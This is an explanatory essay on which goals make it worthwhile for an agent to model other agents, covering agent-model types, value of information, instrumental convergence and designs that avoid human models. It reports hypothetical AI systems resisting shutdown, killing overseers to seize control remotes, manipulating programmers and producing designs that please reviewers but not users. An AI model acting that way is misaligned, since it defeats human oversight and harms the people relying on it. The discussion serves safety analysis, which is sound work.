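# Which goals make it useful for an agent to model other agents

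## What it means to model another agent, and how to measure what the model is worth

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses its actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a chess program or a delivery robot. Most agents share their surroundings with other agents and can try to work out what those others will do. An agent model is any internal representation that an agent uses to predict or influence another agent. Building one takes observation, memory and computing time that the agent could use for something else. Whether the model is worth building depends on the agent's goal and on how well the agent could guess the other's actions without it.

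### Goals, and the choice of which abilities to build

The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) allows a goal to be either a specific state of the environment that the agent tries to reach or an objective function, a rule for scoring outcomes, that it tries to maximize. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) includes the goal state in the score and requires the two to be consistent. For example, an agent whose goal is to reach a certain place should not lose points for arriving there. Scores are more useful here because they can be used to measure how much better an agent does with a model than without one.

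An agent's final goal is what it wants for its own sake, and anything it wants only for what it leads to has instrumental value. In *True Believers*, an essay on what it takes to have beliefs, Dennett (1981) tells the two apart by repeatedly asking why the agent wants something. Someone who wants a train ticket can be asked why, and the questions typically end at an answer such as comfort or the absence of pain. An agent could in principle want to understand other agents because they interest it. It is harder to say when an agent without that interest would still have reason to model them.

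An agent that can improve its own abilities, by practice or, if it is software, by changing its own code, has to choose whether to get better at modelling others. Most creatures and programs don't face this choice, because evolution or a designer has settled how much they can grasp about others. Computing time used to predict other agents can't also be used to build a better map or a faster planner, so the agent has to weigh the time modelling takes now against its benefit to many later decisions.

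Modelling another agent can take a lot of computing resources. Albrecht and Stone point out that an agent may need mⁿ separate probability distributions to predict another agent from the last n observations, if each observation can take m values. With ten values and six observations, that makes a million distributions. They also expect modelling to get only a small fraction of the available computing power in practice, because perception, communication and planning need it too. Some writers nevertheless hold that agent models are a case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals make the same means useful. Judging that claim requires knowing what kinds of model there are and how to measure their value.

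### Five grades of agent model

Albrecht and Stone define a model as a function that takes part of the observed history of an interaction and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, its goal, or its general style of play. The definition doesn't specify how the function works, and models vary greatly in how much of a mind they represent the other agent as having.

The crudest option is to ascribe nothing to other agents and treat them as noise. A commuter does this if he knows that the bridge jams on three mornings out of five but thinks of the jams as he thinks of fog, without considering the other drivers. Some planning methods deliberately do the same at their lowest level. They treat the actions of others as part of the environment's randomness and solve what remains as a problem for one agent.

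A behavioural model predicts the other agent's actions without attributing beliefs or desires to it. The classic example is fictitious play, which dates from 1951. Each player counts how often the other has made each move and uses the frequencies as probabilities for the next move. If the opponent has played rock in half of all rounds, and paper and scissors equally often, the player replies with paper. Overall frequencies miss any pattern that depends on circumstances, so later methods make the counts conditional on the last move, or on the last several. The right amount of conditioning is hard to choose, because too little makes the predictions unreliable and too much makes the agent learn too slowly for the model to be useful.

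Type-based reasoning avoids the slow start. The agent begins with a set of types, each a complete specification of how some agent behaves, and shifts its confidence towards the types that predicted what it has seen. If the set contains the right type, or one close to it, a few observations may be enough. Albrecht and Stone stress that the probabilities only rank the types against one another, so if no type in the set is close, the agent can still put all its confidence in one that is badly wrong, as long as the others fit the observations even less well.

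Theory of mind means predicting an agent by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to it, and psychologists call using it mentalising. Dennett's account starts from two simpler strategies. In the physical stance, one predicts what a thing will do from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. In the design stance, one assumes that it will do what its maker designed it to do. Almost anyone can predict this way when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but if something stops the clock from working as designed, one has to return to the physical stance. In the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

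The intentional stance gives a lot of predictive power for little information. A chess player usually has many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering, and the stance picks out those few. It is poor at fine detail, so it can't predict a stockbroker's exact trades, though it may well predict that she will not buy utilities today. Dennett also argues that any system whose behavior the stance reliably predicts is a believer in the full sense, and he repeats in *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) that the system's internals do not matter. One can use the stance without accepting this. Someone who finds it convenient to think of a thermostat as wanting the room warmer has a theory-of-mind model of the thermostat, whether or not it really wants anything.

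Mentalising may help an agent predict behaviour in situations that a good behavioural model does not cover. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) argues that methods which extrapolate patterns cannot explain why people act as they do, and that only theory of mind has the potential to cope with rare situations, for which no pattern is on record. He concedes that the mechanism is an open question, since a theory of mind must itself come from observation. It seems safer to claim only that an agent will find it hard to extend its predictions to new circumstances if it has just watched what another does. If it has also inferred what the other wants, it can work out which actions would serve that want, even in circumstances neither has met. This method assumes that the other acts rationally, but people often make mistakes.

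Psychologists also disagree about how mentalising gets done. In theory-theory, the predictor holds something like a body of hypotheses about minds and tests them as a scientist would. In simulation-theory, it runs its own reasoning with the other agent's beliefs and desires as inputs and uses the result as its prediction. Simulation needs little extra machinery because the predictor reuses its own reasoning, but it works only to the extent that the two minds are alike. Cuzzolin recommends it as the starting point for machines that have no evidence yet about the other agent.

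A recursive model is a model of another agent that includes that agent's model of oneself. In a penalty kick, a striker who shoots to his right from habit is reasoning at level 0. A goalkeeper who dives to that side is at level 1, and a striker who foresees the dive and shoots left is at level 2. Zhu and colleagues build their framework on a similar hierarchy, in which an agent at each level computes its best response to agents at the levels below. Each additional level adds a planning problem. In one of their two versions, the agent assumes that others are spread across all the lower levels, and it must solve the whole set of problems again whenever its estimate of the spread changes. They published the framework without experiments, so the evidence on how many levels are useful comes from other work that Albrecht and Stone report. Camerer and colleagues fitted a similar hierarchy to a large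 body of human play and found that people reason about 1.5 steps deep on average. De Weerd and colleagues had artificial agents play repeated rock-paper-scissors and negotiate with each other, and found no significant benefit from reasoning beyond level 2.

The kind of model that takes the most computation is a detailed simulation, which reproduces the workings of the other agent instead of summarising them. Nobody has one of a human being. Dennett discusses an imaginary case, which he credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which Martians are so good at physics that they can predict people particle by particle. In Dennett's version, a Martian and an Earthling compete to predict what will happen after Mrs Gardner takes a phone call. They observe her learning that someone dear to her is coming home within the hour with the boss, and asking for a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts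 that a car will pull up and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after many calculations, including how the car will slow at an intersection five miles away and so avoid a collision. Dennett concludes that a Martian who never attributes beliefs misses a real pattern. The story also illustrates that two models can require vastly different amounts of computation but give the same prediction, and so be equally useful to someone deciding how many places to lay for dinner.

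Albrecht and Stone sort the research into seven methods, which do not correspond neatly to these five grades. Policy reconstruction, for example, includes both simple counting and attempts to infer what an agent is trying to maximise.

| Method | What the model predicts | A main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Policy reconstruction | Probability of each action | May need many observations |
| Type-based reasoning | Probability of each action, from a set of known types | Goes wrong if no known type fits |
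| Classification | A label such as "aggressive", or a number | Needs much data, usually in advance |
| Plan recognition | The goal and, roughly, the actions to come | The list of possible plans may be incomplete |
| Recursive reasoning | The next action | Expensive; assumes a rational opponent |
| Graphical models | Probability of each action, from a diagram of the agent's decision and preferences | Copes badly with long sequences of decisions |
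| Group modelling | Joint actions, goals or plans of a group | Members depend on one another in complex ways |

The survey calls borderline cases implicit modelling. For example, a poker program may have several ready-made strategies, each good against a certain type of opponent, and switch to whichever has been winning. It never predicts anything about its opponent, but its choice of strategy still reflects something about how that opponent plays.

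### What a model is worth

The value of a model is the best expected result with the model minus the best expected result without it, not counting the resources the model uses. In an example with invented numbers, a courier has to take a parcel to a village by one of two roads. Another driver always blocks one of them, road A with probability 0.6 and road B otherwise. The courier must choose a road before finding out which one is blocked. Delivery is worth 10 and failure 0.

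Without a model, the courier treats the other driver as noise and takes road B, which is open six times in ten, for an expected result of 6. The courier then gets a predictor that is right 80% of the time, whichever road the driver blocks. The table shows what each choice adds to the expected result under each prediction.

| Courier's choice | Prediction: A blocked | Prediction: B blocked | Expected result |
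|---|---|---|---|
| Always road A | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Always road B | 4.8 | 1.2 | 6 |
| The road predicted open | 4.8 | 3.2 | 8 |

The entry 4.8, for instance, is the 0.6 chance that the driver blocks A, times the 0.8 chance that the predictor gets this right, times 10. Acting on the predictions yields 8, so the predictor is worth 2. A perfect predictor would yield 10 and be worth 4, which is the most that any model of this driver, however deep, can be worth to a courier with this goal.

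A predictor that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing to the courier. When it predicts that B is blocked, the courier's prior knowledge points just as strongly to A, so taking B regardless does equally well. If its accuracy is between 40% and 60%, the courier should ignore it, because any information it carries about the driver is too weak to change the best route. Dennett gives a similar example, in which we predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. The prediction is correct, but we already knew the lectern would stay put.

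The ceiling of 4 also depends on how often the driver blocks each road. If he blocked road A nine times in ten, the courier would get 9 without any model, and perfect foresight would add only 1. If he chose by tossing a fair coin, perfect foresight would add 5.

The courier must then weigh the gain from a predictor against the effort of building it. Suppose the 80% predictor takes effort worth 50 to build. At a gain of 2 per trip, it takes 25 trips to recover that effort, so a courier with ten trips left should not build it. The calculation is the same whether the predictor rests on a theory of the driver's motives or on the discovery that he blocks road A on weekdays. Equally accurate predictors are equally valuable here, so the courier should choose the one that takes less effort to build.

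### The same roads with four different goals

Suppose the roads and the driver stay the same, but the courier's goal is now to photograph a hill that is visible from both roads, even from behind the roadblock. This goal is self-contained, meaning its success does not depend on what any other agent does, wants or feels. The best expected result is the same with or without the predictor, so the model is worth 0, and even a perfect model would be worth 0.

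Delivering the parcel is a shared-world goal because the other driver's actions can help or hinder it, even though he is not part of the goal. The courier's only interest in him is where he will stop, and a model of him can be worth anything from 0 to 4, as above.

Suppose next that the courier wants the other driver to carry the parcel. This is a goal with others as means, because the courier reaches it through what another agent does or decides. The road predictor is now useless, since the courier needs a conditional prediction of how the driver would respond to something the courier does. Say that the courier can make one offer, either money or a favour in return, that the driver would accept only one of the two, and that money is the better guess, with probability 0.6. The arithmetic again gives 6, 8 and 10, although the content of the model has changed.

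Finally, the courier may want to leave the driver satisfied. This is a goal with others as ends, because success is defined by another agent's preferences or mental states. The courier needs some representation of what the driver wants to judge whether it has succeeded, whereas in the other three cases it could recognise success without modelling anyone (the photograph is in the camera, or the parcel is in the village). A representation of a person's behaviour, judgement or preferences is a human model, and people have built such models for this purpose. Albrecht and Stone mention a method for choosing which questions to ask patients in a clinical trial to learn their preferences.

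Whether a goal is self-contained or shared-world depends on the world as well as on the goal. If the other driver has a tall van and often parks it in front of the view, photographing the hill becomes a shared-world goal, and predicting what he will do becomes useful. Much of the disagreement about how widely agent models are useful is about how many goals would stay self-contained in a world as crowded as ours.

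### Why free information cannot hurt a lone chooser

No model in these cases had a negative value, which follows from a theorem. In a 1967 note, the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent who maximises expected utility (the average score of an act, weighted by probability) never expects to do worse by making a free observation before choosing. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea behind the theorem further back, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a paper Hosiasson published in 1931 and a proof by L. J. Savage in 1954.

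The reason is short. An agent that observes first can still do whatever it would have done anyway, and it can also do something different for each thing it might see. In symbols, let a stand for an act, h for a state of the world, e for a possible observation, P for probability and u for utility. Then

Σₑ maxₐ Σₕ P(h, e) u(a, h) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ Σₕ P(h, e) u(a, h).

On the left the agent picks the best act for each observation, and on the right it must pick one act for all of them. Ahmed and Salow note in *Don't Look Now* that the sum of the maxima is never less than the maximum of the sums. In the courier's table, the left side is 4.8 + 3.2 = 8, the sum of the best entries in each prediction column, and the right side is 6, from the best single row. The gain is positive unless the same act is best whatever the agent observes, as with the 55% predictor and the hill. Graves (1989), in *The Total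 Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to agents that update on evidence they are unsure of.

In Good's theorem, "free" information costs no money, takes no time and forgoes no other opportunity. No agent model is free in that sense. The theorem shows that a model's expected value to an agent choosing alone is at least zero before subtracting the money, time and opportunities it uses up.

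The floor also holds only in expectation, as calculated from the agent's own beliefs. Suppose the courier believes the predictor is 80% reliable, but it is actually no better than a coin flip. A courier who follows it delivers the parcel half the time, for an average of 5, but would have averaged 6 by ignoring it. Albrecht and Stone describe a family of methods that guard against this by hedging between the best response to the model and a cautious policy that performs acceptably even if the model is wrong.

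Ahmed and Salow think that the theorem can fail even for a careful agent acting alone. Suppose the agent can glance at a clock with one hand, sixty possible positions and no marks on its face. A glance narrows the position down to the true one and its two neighbours. Someone offers the agent two bets at 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if the position is an odd number and the other paying a dollar if it is even. Before looking, the agent should buy neither, because each bet wins with probability one half. But if the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of these are even, so the bet on even now looks good, but it loses because 53 is odd. The same happens at every position, so an agent that takes the free glance and bets on what it sees is certain to lose 60 cents.

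As its inventors admit, the example depends on the contested premise that one can have a piece of evidence without being able to tell exactly which piece it is. (Anyone who could tell would know that the hand was at the middle of the three positions.) The problem doesn't arise for the courier, whose predictor clearly indicates one road or the other. It might matter more for an agent that judges intentions from a face, because that impression is about as imprecise as a reading from an unmarked dial.

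Good's proof also requires that making the observation not affect anything on which the success of the agent's acts depends. Checking a clock meets this condition, but studying another driver may not, because he may act differently once he notices the courier watching him.

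## The view that almost any ambitious goal makes it useful

A courier with one parcel to deliver could gain at most 4 from a model of the other driver. If the courier instead wanted to deliver as many parcels as possible for as long as possible, it would meet thousands of drivers and need fuel, vehicles and permission to use the roads, which other people control. Several writers on advanced artificial intelligence have argued that nearly every goal on this scale gives an agent the same intermediate aims. If they are right, and if pursuing those aims repeatedly involves dealing with other agents, almost any ambitious agent would benefit from being able to model them.

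### From convergent means to models of other agents

The argument begins with self-improvement. An action that makes an agent better at choosing will help it with every later choice, so an agent with almost any long-term goal has a reason to take it. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argued that systems which improve themselves converge on a single architecture, which he traced to John von Neumann's work on microeconomics. Such a system scores possible futures with a utility function and maximises expected utility.

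In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro lists several "drives", which he defines as tendencies that will appear in advanced systems of any design unless something explicitly counteracts them. One example is a machine whose utility is the number of chess games it wins in the future. It can't win any more games if someone turns it off, so it will try to stop them, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. He also expects a chess robot to break into other machines, copy itself and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety.

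Omohundro's argument treats other agents mostly as obstacles. They may steal the system's resources, switch it off or tamper with its utility function. In a November 2007 talk, he added that even a psychopathic agent will behave properly in a society that reliably punishes it by more than it hopes to gain, because the agent will include the punishment in its calculations. His later *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) also treats other agents as suppliers. A system will want what they have, and may trade, manipulate, steal or kill to get it. It can also trade or spy for information.

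Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the standard statement of instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Even a modest-sounding goal can lead an agent to pursue them. An agent that wants only 32 paperclips can use extra resources to keep checking that there are 32, if it has no better use for those resources.

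Bostrom also notes that possible partners may refuse a deal with an agent they can't trust, so the agent might benefit from making it a final goal to keep its commitments, and from letting them verify this. Others may also have preferences about the agent's goals, which gives it a reason to satisfy or frustrate those preferences. In a footnote, he mentions humans as potential threats and as physical resources.

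Neither author puts modelling other agents on his list. The reader has to infer that step, which goes roughly like this:

1. An ambitious goal is one that an agent can achieve more fully, or more reliably, with more time, resources or ability.
2. Other agents hold many of the resources, and they can interfere with the agent or bargain with it.
3. What they do depends on what they know and want, and on how the agent treats them.
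4. An agent that can predict them will therefore often make a different and better choice than one that can't.

If this is right, an ambitious goal rarely stays self-contained. A program whose goal is to calculate a hundred digits of pi could ignore the rest of the world, but one whose goal is to calculate as many digits as possible needs electricity and chips. People own these and may want them for something else, so the goal becomes a shared-world goal. If the program buys the chips, people become a means to its goal as well. An ambitious goal also makes the effort of learning about people matter less. Ten trips were too few for the courier to recover the effort of building a predictor, but an agent with a million decisions ahead could recover it if what it learns about one person helps it with the next.

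The fourth step is the weak one, because "often" is vague. Bostrom himself points out that an agent with reliable expert advice may not need much knowledge of its own. He also mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. In another of his examples, an agent's probabilities are inconsistent, so a clever bookie could sell it a set of bets that is certain to lose. If the agent doesn't expect to meet such a bookie, it has little reason to make its beliefs consistent, so the value of clear thinking in this case depends on which other agents are around.

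### Armstrong's crystal ball

Stuart Armstrong's *Toy model* of convergent goals includes a device for predicting other agents, so we can use the model to check which agents would want the device. Agent A wants exactly one box to end up in a flagged square. Agent B, which is more capable, gets a reward for every box it pushes there. In an earlier version of the model, a sufficiently rational B runs over a limited A and then pushes in the boxes one by one. Armstrong adds three variants of B with different goals, including one whose goal is the exact opposite of B's.

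He also gives the agents more to fight over. There are now two A agents, each with a remote control. One remote can turn off any B agent, and the other can replace any B agent's goal with the goal of another. Whoever runs over an A gets its remote. The environment also contains a pair of winged shoes, which make the wearer much faster, and a crystal ball, which helps its owner predict what the others will do.

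| Agent | Goal | What the crystal ball would help it do |
|---|---|---|
| B | As many boxes as possible in the square | Get rid of the A agents before they switch it off |
| B− | The opposite of B's goal | Get rid of the A agents if they could move boxes or build something that can |
| BA | Exactly one box in the square, as A wants | Stop the A agents from interrupting the job, or from causing a second box to go in |
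| BA# | Keep as many A agents safe as possible | Seize a remote from one A, to protect the other from the risks it might take |

With only one B-type agent on the grid, Armstrong finds the results "only mildly supportive" of convergence, because so much depends on the situation. BA has no conflict with A agents that fully understand the situation, and B− can ignore A agents that cannot affect the boxes. He then puts all four B-type agents on the grid together and has the A agents occasionally press a random button. B, B− and BA now all want to kill both A agents and take their remotes, using any shoes or crystal balls they can find. BA# wants to kill only one, then use that agent's remote to shut down or change its own rivals. Armstrong concludes that agents with different goals converge more strongly on the same behaviour when the environment is richer and more competitive and success brings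 higher rewards.

This account of why predictions are more valuable in a crowded world seems plausible. An agent alone with two clumsy A agents has little use for predictions except to catch them. With three capable rivals on the grid, its best move depends on which of them will reach a remote first. But Armstrong reasoned through these cases without simulating them, and he admits that negotiation between several agents is hard to model. The agent also only has to fetch the crystal ball, so the example can't show whether an agent would build one.

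He suggests two ways to implement the ball. The owner could choose last, knowing what everyone else has chosen, which amounts to having a perfect behavioural model. Or it could see the whole of a grid that is partly hidden from the others, so that it knows where they are but must still work out where they will go. Neither version involves mentalising, so the example supports the value of prediction but doesn't show how deep the model should be.

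### Why a competent agent must encode a model of its world

A separate line of work asks whether a capable agent could manage without a model. In 1970 Conant and Ashby published the good regulator theorem, which supposedly proves that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects that the proof shows only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent which makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a rule with no randomness in it, which Conant and Ashby then interpret as a model. Even a rule that prescribes the same action in every state would count as a model by this standard, so a courier that always takes road B would have a model of the other driver.

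Richens and colleagues replace this with a theorem about agents that can pursue many goals. They assume an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. Every state must be reachable from every other, the agent must have at least two actions, and the probability that an action in one state leads to another must never change. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. In their example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, or find an engineer and report the fault.

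The agent needs to be good at these goals, though not perfect. For every goal of up to n steps,

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success.

This is the regret bound, and δ is the largest share of the achievable success that the agent may forgo. The theorem states that anyone who can observe which actions such an agent chooses for which goals can work out an estimate of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

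√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof uses goals that make the agent choose between two incompatible alternatives. Suppose that a door opens 30% of the time when the agent pushes it. The agent can achieve its goal either by pressing a red button and then having the door open at most k times in a hundred pushes, or by pressing a blue button and then having it open more than k times. A competent agent presses blue if k is 5 and red if k is 60. By trying every k, we find that the agent switches at about 30, which reveals the probability that the door opens. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, and the error bound allows for this.

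With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and at most 0.02 for goals of 1,001 steps. For two-step goals the bound is about 0.75, which is uninformative. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered fairly accurate probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

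Richens and Everitt had proved a related result in 2024. An agent that keeps doing well when its environment changes in enough different ways must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what. Adapting to such changes takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed environment. For example, if two guards always give the same answer because one copies the other, a traveller can plan without knowing which one is copying, but needs to know it to predict what will happen when one of them is replaced.

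In these theorems, the agent gets its goal or its environment as an explicit input. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) ask what an agent must remember when nobody tells it which of several environments it is in. They prove that if two environments demand different actions in the same visible situation, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must reach that situation with different memories in each. For example, suppose some officers at a border post accept bribes, others arrest anyone who offers one, and they all look the same. A traveller who reliably gets across must have learned something earlier about which kind of officer is on duty, and must still remember it.

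They also calculate how different the memories must be, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Each environment reduces the figure from 1 by

ε / (ρ × d × g),

where ε is how far the agent falls short of the best possible result, ρ is the minimum chance that a near-optimal agent reaches the critical situation, d is the discount for the delay before it gets there, and g is the cost of acting wrongly. If the traveller always reaches the desk, the discount is 0.9, a mistake costs 5 and the shortfall is 0.45, each environment takes off 0.1, so the difference must be at least 0.8. The agent doesn't have to distinguish environments in which the same actions are best. If one officer takes bribes out of greed and another out of fear of his boss, the traveller can treat them alike.

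In a second theorem, Yamin and colleagues suppose that the memory also holds enough information to predict how well each action would serve a range of test goals. If it does, one can reconstruct from it roughly what each action would lead to next.

### How far the theorems reach

Richens and colleagues prove their result for a single agent in its environment. They suggest that it could make some theories of the origin of intelligence unnecessary, including the theory that complex social life drove it, because even simple navigation tasks require a lone agent to have a world model. To apply the theorem to other agents, we have to treat them as parts of the environment, like a door. A guard who opens a gate for 70% of the people who show a badge then adds one more transition probability to the environment.

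This theorem doesn't apply to an agent with one narrow goal, because nothing requires it to do well at the others. An ambitious final goal might still require competence at a wide range of things, because it breaks up into many subgoals. This argument has some force, since the proof uses only n composite goals and not every goal. But an agent that picks its own subgoals can avoid the ones that would require it to understand people. For example, it might generate its own electricity instead of learning to negotiate with a power company. The memory theorem is harder to avoid, because it applies even to a single goal if different kinds of officer stand in the way of it.

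Other agents also learn, whereas the theorem about world models requires fixed transition probabilities. Suppose the guard becomes suspicious after seeing the same badge three times. Counting the guard's suspicion as part of the state would make the probabilities fixed again, but the theorem also requires the agent to observe the whole state, and it can't observe suspicion directly. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible. Yamin and colleagues allow a hidden variable, but it stays fixed within an episode. Their theorem therefore covers a traveller who must find out what kind of officer is on duty, but not one whose behaviour is changing the officer's mind.

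The theorems don't require the agent to represent minds, either. "Opens for 70% of badges" models only the guard's behaviour. Even calling this an agent model goes slightly beyond the proof, because Richens and colleagues say they have shown only that the information is encoded in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

Their error bound also allows an agent to be badly wrong about rare events. If a supervisor has a 1% chance of stepping in after a certain action, an agent with δ = 0.1 that can handle 101-step goals may misjudge that chance by up to 1.5 percentage points. It could therefore satisfy the regret bound while behaving as if nobody ever stepped in. The argument from ambition depends heavily on such events, because the people who might switch an agent off rarely do so.

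### Whether randomly chosen goals would favour it

The theorems describe what competent agents must encode, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom claim that agents will have reason to acquire it. Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that this claim conflates what is useful to have with what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him with his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Likewise, an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be wrong to improve its own mind first, because that would delay the milk.

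To find out which means are convergent, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with randomly chosen desires. Every possible world gets a score. No world has a higher expected score than any other, and one world's score gives no information about another's. So given any two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With more than two options, some biases appear. Under a slightly stronger assumption about how the scores vary, Sia tends to favour actions that leave less to chance. In many decisions, she also tends to keep her desires as they are and to favour options that leave her more choices later. For instance, if she can take one prize today or wait for any of nine others, she will take today's only if she prefers it to all nine, which has a probability of one in ten.

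Gallow finds no such bias towards survival, resources, technology or cognitive improvement. Learning to model others would count as cognitive improvement, and he suspects that cognitive improvement leaves more to chance, because Sia can't foresee what she will choose once she is smarter. But the bias he does find, towards keeping choices open, might favour modelling. A predictor increases the courier's plans from two (road A and road B) to four, because the courier can also take whichever road is predicted to be open, or whichever is predicted to be blocked.

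Gallow's objection works well against the claim that almost any goal, ambitious or not, makes agent models worth pursuing. It seems weaker against the claim about ambitious goals, because his way of drawing desires at random almost never produces such a goal. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, and likes a world with a million of them, will like a world with a million and one slightly more. Its score for one world can be largely predicted from its score for the other, which Gallow's sampling rules out.

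In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) drops the assumption that the scores are independent and finds some truth in the thesis. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to the possible outcomes. An agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose a position that keeps everything it could do before and adds something new. Free information never shrinks the range, for the same reason it can't hurt a lone chooser in Good's theorem, so he counts acquiring information as a convergent goal.

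The courier's predictor fits Tarsney's account, though he doesn't discuss agent models. Without the predictor, the courier can make the chance of delivery anything from 0.4 to 0.6, depending on how it chooses between the roads. With the 80% predictor, the range is 0.2 to 0.8. A courier that wants the parcel to arrive can therefore raise its chance of success from 0.6 to 0.8, and so can a saboteur who wants the parcel to get stuck. Like Armstrong's B and B−, they have opposite goals but the same reason to want the predictor. The photographer of the hill, who doesn't care about the parcel, still gains nothing from the predictor.

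This assumes that the agent is indifferent to predicting itself. Gallow allows Sia to prefer not knowing the future, in which case free information could leave her worse off by her own standards. Tarsney addresses such preferences by arguing that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, we should think it no more likely to dislike a means for its own sake than to like it. That seems fair, but it only supports a claim about what agents tend to do, and individual agents can still be exceptions.

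They also seem to disagree with Armstrong about the effect of competition. Tarsney expects an agent's incentive to seek power to predict its behaviour best when the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, and much less well in a crowded world where seeking power is risky and forecloses other good options. Bostrom likewise warns that the possibility of powerful rivals complicates his argument in ways nobody fully understands. Armstrong's agents converge more when they have rivals, but on his grid an agent can seize control by running someone over. Where that seldom works, agents might give up on seizing control and still have plenty of use for predicting each other.

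When an agent has to choose between modeling others and using its resources in another way, Tarsney's ranking often doesn't settle the choice. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One tool lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one of them to a half and leaves each of the others at a sixth. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome should take the first tool, because the second would still leave a one-in-six chance of that outcome. An agent that wants only to bring about one outcome should take the second, which gives it a one-in-two chance instead of one in three. A model of a dangerous rival resembles the first tool, and a faster planner might resemble the second. If an ambitious agent has the resources for only one of them, we can't say which it should choose without knowing what it wants.

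## The view that the task decides

Several researchers have argued that a system's need for human models depends on what its designers ask it to do. An agent with an ambitious goal of its own might benefit from predicting almost anyone, but people who build AI systems usually want something narrower. A system that predicts how proteins fold, for example, seems to need much less knowledge about people than one that sells insurance. The researchers thought a system that understands people well could be more dangerous, so they wanted to know how much useful work a system could do without that understanding.

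### An AI that may not model minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky's "behaviorist genie" is a drastic version of the idea. In Bostrom's terminology, a genie is an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. The entry *Behaviorist genie* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a genie whose designers have kept it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. The name presumably comes from behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour without appealing to mental states.

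The restriction is a response to several dangers. If an AI modelled a person in enough detail, the model might be able to suffer, and the AI might mistreat it. Bostrom calls this mind crime, and it could also happen by accident in the AI's other internal processes. An AI that understood its programmers could manipulate them. If it reasoned closely about a distant superintelligence or an alien civilisation, the threats or offers it imagined might influence its actions. Understanding minds might also help the AI improve its own.

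Yudkowsky thinks an AI with this restriction could still understand material objects and technology extremely well, which might be enough for some achievements that would change the course of events. It would still need most of the other safety measures that any genie needs, and it would lose some obvious ways of learning what its users value.

The boundary is hard to draw. The designers would need a reliable way to tell when the AI was modelling a human, including when it was modelling something that people only partly affect. Many things fit that description, such as the height of a river below a dam, which depends on when the operators open the gates. Human monitors could approve each new subject before the AI models it, but Arbital notes that this would take a lot of vigilance if the AI proposed a new one every second.

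How much the restriction harms the AI's performance depends on what the approved class contains. A sensible class would probably include behavioural models such as the rule "the gates usually open at six". Where such rules predict well enough, as they could for the courier, a ban on mentalising would do no harm. It would do a lot of harm in a task where the AI has to predict how people will react to something new.

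A commenter on Arbital doubts that anyone would accept such a large loss of effectiveness for safety, and argues that if an AI is safe only as long as it doesn't think about people, it has a deep flaw that will probably cause trouble in another way. The second objection seems right about an AI that would turn on its users as soon as it understood them. It is weaker against a restriction meant as one safeguard among several, which is how Yudkowsky presents it.

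### Why a designer might want to leave human models out

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant make a more practical case. They imagine engineers using a very capable AI to design the mass transit system for a new city. The engineers first run it on invented data about a city, then on stranger data to see whether it can handle it. The designs look reasonable, and the AI supplies arguments and measurements to support them. The engineers must then decide whether to run it on the real city and build what it proposes.

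Engineers reviewing an AI's transport design can only check whether it looks good to them. Kumar and Garrabrant think the reliability of this check depends on whether the AI models humans. If the AI models transport but not people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also models what people approve of, it may have found a design that suits the engineers better than the passengers.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of an AI's designs are good and that reviewers pass all of those. If the AI knows nothing about the reviewers, perhaps 10% of its bad designs also pass. A design that passes is then good with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. If the AI has learned what the reviewers look for and 80% of its bad designs pass, the probability falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or about 56%. The reviewers' approval is then much weaker evidence that a design is good, even though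 they are just as careful as before.

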